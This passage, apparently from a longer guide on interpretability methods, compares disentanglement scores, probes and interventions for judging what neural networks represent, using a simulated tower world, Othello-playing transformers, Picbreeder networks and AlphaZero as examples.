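code 1 = z₁ + εz₂

code 2 = εz₁ + z₂

Joshi and colleagues showed that the correlation of each code with its matched factor is

(1 + ερ) / √(1 + ε² + 2ερ)

The table gives the MCC for ε = 0.5, and for an encoder whose two codes are both simply z₁ + z₂.

| Correlation between the factors | MCC with ε = 0.5 | MCC with two identical codes |
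|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The amount of mixing is the same in every row. MCC approaches 1 because the factors become nearly interchangeable, so a code that follows one also follows the other. The encoder in the last column still scores 0.97, even though it cannot separate the factors at all. This problem could arise even in a carefully designed world, because drawing equally from the four groups of towers makes the offsets depend on each other.

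DCI-D has the opposite weakness. It dropped to nearly zero for almost any mixing, so it could not distinguish an encoder that preserves all the information in mixed form from one that preserves none. It can also penalise a perfect encoder, for example when one factor is the cube of another. Each code is then enough to predict both factors, so a flexible probe spreads importance over both codes, which lowers the score. A linear probe need not spread importance this way, because each factor's own code predicts it perfectly.

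Joshi and colleagues recommend R² for correlated factors. This works if the encoder has kept all the information, since a linear probe can undo the mixing at any correlation. It works less well if the encoder has lost some. With a correlation of 0.9, the two identical codes have an R² of 0.95. An encoder that kept z₁ and dropped z₂ would still have an R² of 0.81 for z₂, because z₁ predicts z₂ that well.

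Garg's floor solves the second problem. If O is the other factor, the floor for z₂ is 0.81, and the encoder that dropped z₂ gets a U of zero. In a simulated world, the experimenter can also train the network on correlated factors, then fit and test the probe on scenes where the factors vary independently. For example, if forks and knives always appear together in training, the experimenter can use a picture with only a fork to test whether the network can tell them apart.

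### Dropped factors

When an encoder keeps only some of the factors, MCC scores only those matched to a code, so the missing factors don't lower it. In tests with ten factors, MCC stayed at 1 even when the encoder kept only one. When the factors were independent, R² fell as it should, in proportion to the number dropped.

Joshi and colleagues proved that DCI-D approaches 1 as the sample grows, whichever factors the encoder drops, as long as the factors are independent and the encoder keeps the remaining ones perfectly. No code has any importance for predicting a missing factor, so that factor has no weight in the average. Their accounts of the experiments differ, with one describing perfect scores when nine of ten factors are missing and another describing a steady decline. This may be due to the probe, because some probes rescale importance to the same total for every factor, including those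 they cannot predict. A missing factor would then affect the average.

The simplest way to avoid a misleading average is to report R² for each factor separately. An average of 0.8 over five factors could mean that the network captured all of them fairly well, or that it captured four perfectly and missed the fifth entirely. If the experiment is about the missed factor, the average hides the main result.

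A representation can score low on one factor without having lost information, because two other factors may jointly determine that factor, as current and resistance determine voltage. None of the measures that Joshi and colleagues tested could detect this.

### Why random codes can look good

Joshi and colleagues replaced the representation with random numbers and got an MCC of 0.83 when there were half as many codes as samples.

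The inflation comes from choosing the best match. In a sample of n pictures, the correlation between a factor and an unrelated code is rarely exactly zero. It varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n, which is 0.22 for 20 pictures. With one code to choose from, the typical chance correlation is modest. With ten, MCC can pick the luckiest, and the largest of m such correlations is roughly

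√(2 log m / n)

where log is the natural logarithm. For ten codes and 20 samples this gives 0.48. MCC repeats the choice for every factor and averages the winners, so averaging does not cancel the luck.

| Codes divided by samples | Approximation | MCC observed for random codes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.21 | about 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | about 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | about 0.83 |
| 1.0 | 0.68 | about 0.95 |

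Joshi and colleagues say the columns differ because the approximation is loose when there are few codes and samples. The gap is large, and the observed scores may also come from samples smaller than the ten codes per case that the approximation assumes.

They conclude that the inflation depends on the ratio of codes to samples, and they call MCC unreliable when the ratio exceeds about 0.1. But their formula depends on log m divided by n, so the ratio alone doesn't determine the inflation. With 500 codes and 1,000 samples the ratio is again 0.5, yet the formula gives only 0.11. It is safest to run the random-number comparison with the same numbers of codes, factors and samples. If random codes score 0.3 and the trained network scores 0.4, there is very little evidence that the network has learned the factors.

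R² stayed near zero for random codes because the researchers tested the probe on samples it had not seen, where chance correlations from training do not hold. DCI-D was moderately inflated when samples were scarce, since a probe may then use a few irrelevant codes by chance.

### More codes than factors

The labyrinth network had two codes for two factors, but most networks have far more codes than the simulator has factors. Joshi and colleagues found no measure that was reliable for every kind of larger representation.

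MCC scores a representation too low when several codes together represent one factor, because it allows only one code per factor. For example, a network might represent an agent's heading by its sine and cosine, which determine the angle together but not individually. In the tests, MCC fell from about 0.85 with two codes per factor to about 0.65 with ten, even though the codes together still determined each factor. DCI-D correctly stayed near 1 because each code represented only one factor.

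DCI-D overstates disentanglement when many codes mix the factors linearly. Its score rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 times as many codes as factors to about 0.80 with 10 times as many, although the codes were just as mixed. An experimenter comparing a small network with a large one could therefore mistake the effect of size for better disentanglement.

R² is too low when the codes are nonlinear functions of the factors. If a factor is normally distributed and its code is the factor's cube, the code identifies the factor exactly, but a straight line explains only 60% of the variance. The rank version of MCC would score this code 1. R² also needs more data than MCC in such cases. Joshi and colleagues found that it became reliable only at about 500 samples and varied greatly between runs at 50.

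### Responses to a change in the scene

All of these measures compare codes with factors across separate pictures. Plachouras, Guinot and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks*, argued for also testing how a representation responds when one thing in the input changes. A representation is invariant to a change if it stays the same, and equivariant if it changes in a correspondingly regular way. Formally, an encoder E is equivariant to a transformation T of the input if some transformation T′ of the representation satisfies

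E(T(x)) = T′(E(x))

One study measures equivariance by training a small probe to predict the size of a change to the input from the representations before and after it. The study found that image and speech models with similar probe scores could differ substantially in invariance, equivariance and disentanglement.

The tower simulator makes these tests easy. The experimenter can redraw a tower under different lighting and measure how much the representation changes, or shift one block by 0.15 of its width and check whether a probe can recover the size of the shift. Probes on two networks might both predict the fall with 89% accuracy, even if one network's representation changes completely with the lighting. A probe trained on that network under one lighting condition could then fail under another.

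### Choosing a score and a baseline

| Situation | Usable score | Required baseline |
|---|---|---|
| One concept, and the best possible score is known | U, with the raw score beside it | A floor from simple features, using the same kinds of probe |
| One concept with little headroom | Raw score | The floor and its margin of error |
| The same network tested on two kinds of data | U for each | A new floor and ceiling for each kind of data |
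| A nonlinear probe | Accuracy and selectivity | A control task, and the same probe on the raw factors |
| Independent factors, as many codes as factors | MCC, R² and DCI-D | Random codes with the same numbers of codes and samples |
| Correlated factors | R² for each factor, preferably on scenes where they vary independently | How well the other factors predict each one |
| A factor may be missing | R² for each factor | An encoder built without that factor |
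| More codes than factors | R² and DCI-D together, with the rank version of MCC if codes may bend the factors | Random codes, and mixed and unmixed encoders of the same size built by formula |
| Fewer than about 500 samples | R² on unseen samples, only if the codes are roughly linear in the factors | Random codes, and repeated runs with different samples |

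## When the chosen concepts are the wrong ones

Every measure described so far scores a network against a list of concepts chosen by the experimenter. A network that has learned the same facts in a different form can score low even though it has missed nothing. This happened with networks trained on the board game Othello.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it encloses a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. The enclosed discs then turn over, so a disc can change colour many times.

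In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only the names of the squares played and learned to predict the next one. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorisation can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers chose one of the four possible first moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

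The researchers then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The table gives the range of error rates across the eight layers.

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7–28.9% | 20.4–23.1% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4–26.4% | 1.7–11.3% |

Li and colleagues concluded that the network stored the board in an essentially nonlinear form. If they had used only linear probes, they might have concluded that predicting moves teaches a network very little about the board.

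In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network with different labels. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Linear probes for these labels were up to 99.6% accurate, compared with at most 75.0% for black and white.

The two sets of labels contain the same information once one knows whose turn it is:

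| | Black to move | White to move |
|---|---|---|
| "Mine" | Black disc | White disc |
| "Yours" | White disc | Black disc |

Black discs occupy opposite corners of this table, so no weighted sum of "mine" and "black to move" can separate them from white discs. The probe would have to multiply the two. A linear probe fitted only to positions with black to move would not have this problem, because "mine" and "black" mean the same thing in those positions.

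The relative labels also suit the training objective, which is probably why the network learned them. A move is legal if it encloses the opponent's discs, whichever colour they are, so one rule in terms of "mine" and "yours" replaces two in terms of black and white.

Garg applied the floor and ceiling method to both sets of labels. The floor came from a predictor that assigns each disc to the player who placed it and ignores any later flips. The ceiling is 1 because the moves determine the board.

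| Labels | Floor | Linear probe | Share of headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | 0.80 | 0.74 | −30% |
| Mine, yours, empty | 0.81 | 0.99 | 92% |

The first probe does worse than a predictor that ignores flips, so its score is no evidence that the network tracks them. In Garg's test, a nonlinear probe for black and white recovered 45% of the headroom. Measured against the same floor, Li and colleagues' best nonlinear probe, with an error of 1.7%, would recover about 91%, so the result depends heavily on the probe.

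### Whether the network uses the board

A probe can read information that the network carries but never uses. To test for use, Li and colleagues chose a disc and altered the network's activity x until the nonlinear probe reported a different colour. They did this in small steps:

x ← x − α ∂L/∂x

Here L is the probe's error measured against the altered board, and α is the step size. They repeated the change in several successive layers because later layers also draw on unaltered information and could restore the original disc.

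If the network uses the board, it should now predict the moves that are legal on the altered board. The researchers counted each legal move it missed and each illegal move it included as an error. Over 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the activity alone. On boards that no legal game can reach, it averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59. The result on unreachable boards is especially good evidence that the network uses the board, because it cannot have learned its response to them from examples.

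Nanda and colleagues got similar results with a simpler change. They added the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activity in each layer, which reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the direction for "empty" made the network treat a disc as missing, with an average of 0.02 errors. Adding a fixed direction is less likely to steer the output by accident than searching through a nonlinear probe.

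However, the network can also predict moves without relying on its internal board. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues sometimes found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. As the board fills up, an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so the network may need only a shortcut. But changing the internal board still worked late in the game, with 0.11 errors on average. The network apparently uses both methods, which researchers could not have learned from a probe score.

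### What later Othello studies added

Nanda and colleagues also found a linear representation of which discs had just turned over, a concept missing from the original list. Removing this representation for one disc changed the predicted moves, though less cleanly than editing the board did.

Singh, Wen and colleagues looked for rules in individual neurons in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). They fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to each neuron's activity. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of 2,048 neurons. They then switched off neurons that detected one pattern of discs that makes a square legal. For squares outside the central 4-by-4 area, the probability of the move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the positions with that pattern, but in only 0.76% of those where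 a different pattern made the move legal. The tenfold difference supports the rules, but the 7.7% figure is low, which suggests that the network has other ways to find the same moves.

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, found a more compact description of the board. A standard linear probe needs 64 × 3 = 192 separate directions, one for each possible state of each square. Their probe learns one vector r(s) for each square and one vector f(c) for each state, and combines them:

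score(s, c) = r(s)ᵀ B f(c)

The matrix B comes from the network's activity and links squares to their states. This probe was also about 99% accurate, with 56,582 parameters instead of 98,304. Editing B changed the predicted moves as expected, even when the researchers altered several squares at once. Both a list of 192 separate facts and a list of squares and states therefore describe the network accurately, but only the second, shorter list shows what the 192 facts have in common.

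The concepts on these lists describe the board at one moment. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) probed for the rules that govern how the board changes. Linear probes separated legal moves from illegal ones and distinguished three violations: playing on an occupied square, enclosing no discs, and moving out of turn. Cao and colleagues did not test whether the network uses these distinctions.

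### Several correct descriptions of one circuit

In Othello, one set of labels fitted the network better than the other. Joshi and colleagues give an example in which several descriptions are equally right. An electric current flows through a resistor, and instruments measure the surrounding temperature T, the resistance R, the current I and the voltage V. Two laws connect these quantities:

R = R₀(1 + α(T − T₀))

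V = IR

R₀ is the resistance at a reference temperature T₀, and α determines how strongly resistance changes with temperature. Four quantities with two constraints leave two degrees of freedom. Temperature and current are enough to calculate resistance and voltage, but the reverse also works.

The theorem on equivalent factorings also allows many descriptions, but most are mixtures that nobody would choose as concepts. Here, every alternative consists of quantities that physicists use. Joshi and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the task and that nobody can work it out from the representation alone.

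Suppose a network stores temperature and current, and the experimenter probes for temperature, current, resistance and voltage. A linear probe can recover resistance exactly because resistance is linear in temperature. Voltage is harder to recover because it contains the product of current and temperature. If current and resistance vary independently, and each has a standard deviation of half its mean, the best linear probe explains only 89% of the variance in voltage. The network stores everything needed to compute voltage, and the probe misses the other 11% only because voltage is not linear in the stored quantities.

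### What a failed match shows

The same mistake is possible with the tower. Suppose a network represents how far the worst-balanced part of the tower overhangs its support, with positive numbers for the right and negative numbers for the left. A tower falls if the number is far enough from zero in either direction, but a linear probe has only one threshold, so it detects only the falls to one side. If half of all towers stand and the rest fall equally often to each side, the probe matches the stability rule 75% of the time. It predicts the actual outcome 72.5% of the time, well below the oracle's 95%. With the labels "left", "stands" and "right", a linear probe could match the stability rule exactly.

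A failed linear probe shows only that the network does not hold the concept in a form the probe can read. The experimenter should next try a stronger probe. If that probe also fails to beat the floor on this network, but succeeds on a network known to hold the concept, this network probably does not contain the information.

If the stronger probe succeeds, the network may hold the concept in another form, or the probe may be working it out from the raw input. Testing the same kind of probe on an untrained network helps to separate these possibilities. In Othello, nonlinear probes did far better on the trained network than on the untrained one, so much of their accuracy clearly came from what the network had learned. This was a good reason to look for better labels.

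### When a concept is readable but badly organised

A successful probe can also mislead. Li and colleagues trained another network on about 140,000 games from Othello championships. Nonlinear probes for its board were wrong only 9.4% of the time in the best layer. But Cao and colleagues describe later work by Vafa and colleagues in which a network trained on championship games did not treat the same board as the same state. It could predict a move after one sequence and reject it after another that led to the same position. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid.

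The objective was the same as for the random games, but the championship games were fewer and reflected human strategy. The comparison does not show which of these differences mattered, only that a readable board does not necessarily work as a single, general concept.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) proposes that training towards a fixed objective tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". A representation is fractured if it handles one concept with several unconnected mechanisms, such as one for addition in calculus and another for addition in physics. It is entangled if concepts that should be independent affect one another, for example if changing the hair colour in a generated picture also changes the foliage behind it. The opposite is a unified factored representation, which has one mechanism for each concept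 and keeps different concepts independent.

Their evidence comes from small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network receives a pixel's horizontal position, vertical position and distance from the centre, and outputs that pixel's colour. Repeating this for every pixel produces the picture. The experimenter can plot any hidden unit's activity in the same way to see what it contributes.

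One set of networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose which pictures would produce the next generation. An evolutionary algorithm varied the networks' weights and gradually added units and connections. Kumar and colleagues converted these networks into ordinary layered ones without changing what they computed. They then used gradient descent, the standard training method, to make other networks draw the same pictures.

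In the main example, both networks draw the same skull. The evolved one builds it from relatively orderly parts, while the trained one's parts are fractured and entangled. Small changes to the evolved networks' weights were also much better at varying a meaningful aspect of the picture than small changes to the trained networks' weights.

Two networks can draw identical pictures of a simplified face with two eyes but compute them differently. One calculates the distance from the vertical middle line and uses it to draw both eyes, so changing one weight can enlarge both. The other draws each eye with a separate group of units, so the same kind of change enlarges only one. A probe could recover the distance from the middle line in both networks, so neither the output nor the probe would distinguish them.

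### Objections to the fractured representation hypothesis

The two kinds of network differ in too many ways for the comparison to identify a cause. The evolved networks grew gradually, learned by a different method and had no fixed target, while the trained ones had a fixed architecture and a picture to copy. Kumar and colleagues expect evolutionary methods with one fixed objective to cause the problem too, and they don't claim that gradient descent always causes it.

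The choice of pictures may also favour the evolved networks. Evolution reached the skull through a series of earlier pictures and could build on any symmetry it had already found, while the trained network had to reproduce the finished picture without that history. The visitors' choices also favoured pictures that people found interesting, so the evolved networks are not an example of concepts discovered without human guidance.

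It is also unclear how far the result extends. A network that draws only one picture gains little from a general concept because it never has to reuse it. Training a network on many pictures might encourage it to share mechanisms between them. Kumar and colleagues present the connection to large models as an analogy and a hypothesis.

The Othello network suggests that one network can be unified in some respects and fractured in others. Lee and colleagues' probe uses the same three state vectors for all 64 squares. But Singh and colleagues describe a neuron, found earlier by Lin and colleagues, that updates three particular squares after a move on a fourth. Turning over enclosed discs is one rule of the game, yet the network seems to apply at least part of it through many local rules. Some of this repetition may be unavoidable, because the network has to check many lines of discs at once.

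### Four remedies

An experimenter can guard against these mistakes in several ways, and the tower world is simple enough to try all of them.

| Remedy | How to apply it to the tower | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rival lists of concepts | Probe for whether the tower falls, which way it falls, each block's offset from the one beneath, and each block's distance from the middle of the table | The best list may be missing |
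| Interventions | Change the part of the representation that seems to hold the fall, and check whether the network now predicts that the ball will stop | A flexible method can create the effect itself |
| Transfer | Freeze the encoder and train a small model to predict, from a few examples, whether the tower would stand without its top block | The new task may favour one correct description over another |
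| Search without labels | Look for recurring features in the representation, then work out what each one responds to | It may miss concepts that the network has |

The easiest remedy is to test rival lists of concepts, because the simulator can relabel existing scenes and a linear probe trains quickly. As with settings, the experimenter should fix the lists before training and report every result. Each list also needs its own floor score.

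Labels that researchers think of after a network is trained can still be right. Nanda and colleagues found "mine" and "yours" by studying a network that others had already trained. The labels are convincing because the probes worked on held-out games and the interventions worked too.

### How a flexible intervention can mislead

Interventions provide more direct evidence that a network uses a concept, but they can succeed for the wrong reason. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) examined a widely used type of intervention, in which the experimenter begins with an algorithm the network might follow. For the tower, the algorithm could first work out whether the tower falls and then use the answer to predict whether the ball stops.

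Next, the experimenter trains an alignment map, a reversible function that rearranges the network's activity so that one part of it stands for "falls". The experimenter runs the network on a standing tower and on a falling one, copies that part from the falling tower's run into the standing tower's, reverses the map and runs the rest of the network. If the network now predicts that the ball will stop, the swap has worked as it would in the algorithm. The share of swaps that work measures how well the algorithm matches the network.

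Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any reversible function, almost any algorithm matches almost any network perfectly. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as digital pictures are.
- Every layer keeps all the information about the input.
- Some activity in each layer can produce each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
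- The network solves the task.

Under these conditions, the map can recover the whole input from the activity, compute the algorithm's answer, and produce an activity that makes the network give that answer. The map then carries out the algorithm itself, much as a powerful probe can learn a task that the network has not learned.

The same problem appeared even in networks that could not do the task. In one test, a language model reads about one person giving something to another and has to name the recipient. With flexible maps, the proposed algorithm matched models with random weights in 100% of swaps. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained, and their success roughly followed the model's progress on the task.

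The proof does not guarantee that anyone can learn such a map from limited data, or that the map will work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on names that were not in its training data, it did poorly. An experimenter should therefore test the map on combinations of factors left out of its training data, and repeat the procedure on an untrained network.

Allowing only linear maps also helps, but *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some linear maps can still combine causally unrelated features to imitate the expected concept. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject seemed to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

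A linear map can also miss real concepts. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known example of a nonlinear representation that acts as a causal variable in a pretrained large language model, but it describes small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly nonlinear form. Since toy experiments usually use small networks, it seems best to start with a linear map and try more flexible ones only with these controls.

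### Transfer to new tasks

Kumar and colleagues expect fractured networks to generalise poorly where training examples are sparse and to learn new things more slowly. A transfer test can check this without naming the concept involved, so it is useful when the experimenter doubts the list of chosen concepts. This test resembles Bengio's 2019 proposal to judge systems by how quickly they learn and how well they handle unfamiliar situations.

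The choice of task still matters. In the resistor example, a new task that depends on voltage would be easier for a network that stores resistance and voltage than for one that stores temperature and current. A new task that depends on current could be easier for the second network. Both networks have complete information about the circuit, so the experimenter needs to test them on several new tasks before concluding that one is better organised.

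### Searching for concepts that nobody listed

Sparse autoencoders are a common tool for searching without labels. They rewrite a network's activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned collection. Cao and colleagues cite a 2024 report by Huben and colleagues in which sparse autoencoders found only 9 of 180 board features in an Othello network. Linear probes can read the board from an Othello network's activity with about 99% accuracy, so failing to find a feature with an autoencoder is weak evidence that the network lacks it.

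The results also depend on the type of autoencoder. Cao and colleagues tried to detect illegal moves without labels by measuring how much the activity changed between one turn and the next. When they used the raw activity, an illegal move scored higher than a legal one about 68% of the time, where chance is 50%. With the best of eight types of autoencoder, this rose to about 75%.

In chess, a search can find concepts missing from a list chosen in advance. The program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that probes could recover many human chess concepts from its network, but such probes cannot find concepts that people don't have.

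Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for such ideas. For selected positions, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with inferior lines it had considered. They then searched for candidate concepts, each a sparse direction in the network's activity along which the chosen line consistently scored higher than the inferior ones, or consistently lower if the plan was to avoid something.

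Two filters reduced the number of candidates. The first kept a concept only if an earlier version of the network could learn it. The researchers trained that version on positions that illustrated the concept, then checked whether it chose AlphaZero's move more often in new positions. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second removed 27.1% of those that remained, because patterns from human games could describe them about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games.

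Four chess grandmasters then attempted puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's answers, and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Matched AlphaZero's move before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a small pawn advance, which makes a queen sacrifice possible several moves later. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before studying it and two of four afterwards. The grandmaster also called one of AlphaZero's plans "not natural".

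The percentages correspond to 13 of 52 puzzles before and 24 of 52 after, and the fourth player gained only one puzzle. No comparison group studied ordinary AlphaZero positions, so some of the improvement may have come from practice at guessing the program's moves or from easier puzzles. The test with networks included that comparison, and the networks learned more from positions chosen for the concept than from ordinary ones. Schut and colleagues published the work in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

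In a toy world, the experimenter can find out what a new feature means without asking experts, by changing one factor at a time in the simulator and recording how the feature responds. If a feature in the tower network rises when the blocks overhang to the right, falls when they overhang to the left, and does not change with colour or lighting, it probably represents the direction of the lean. The experimenter can add this concept to the list, check by intervention whether the network uses it, and then look for its equivalent in new networks trained on the beam.
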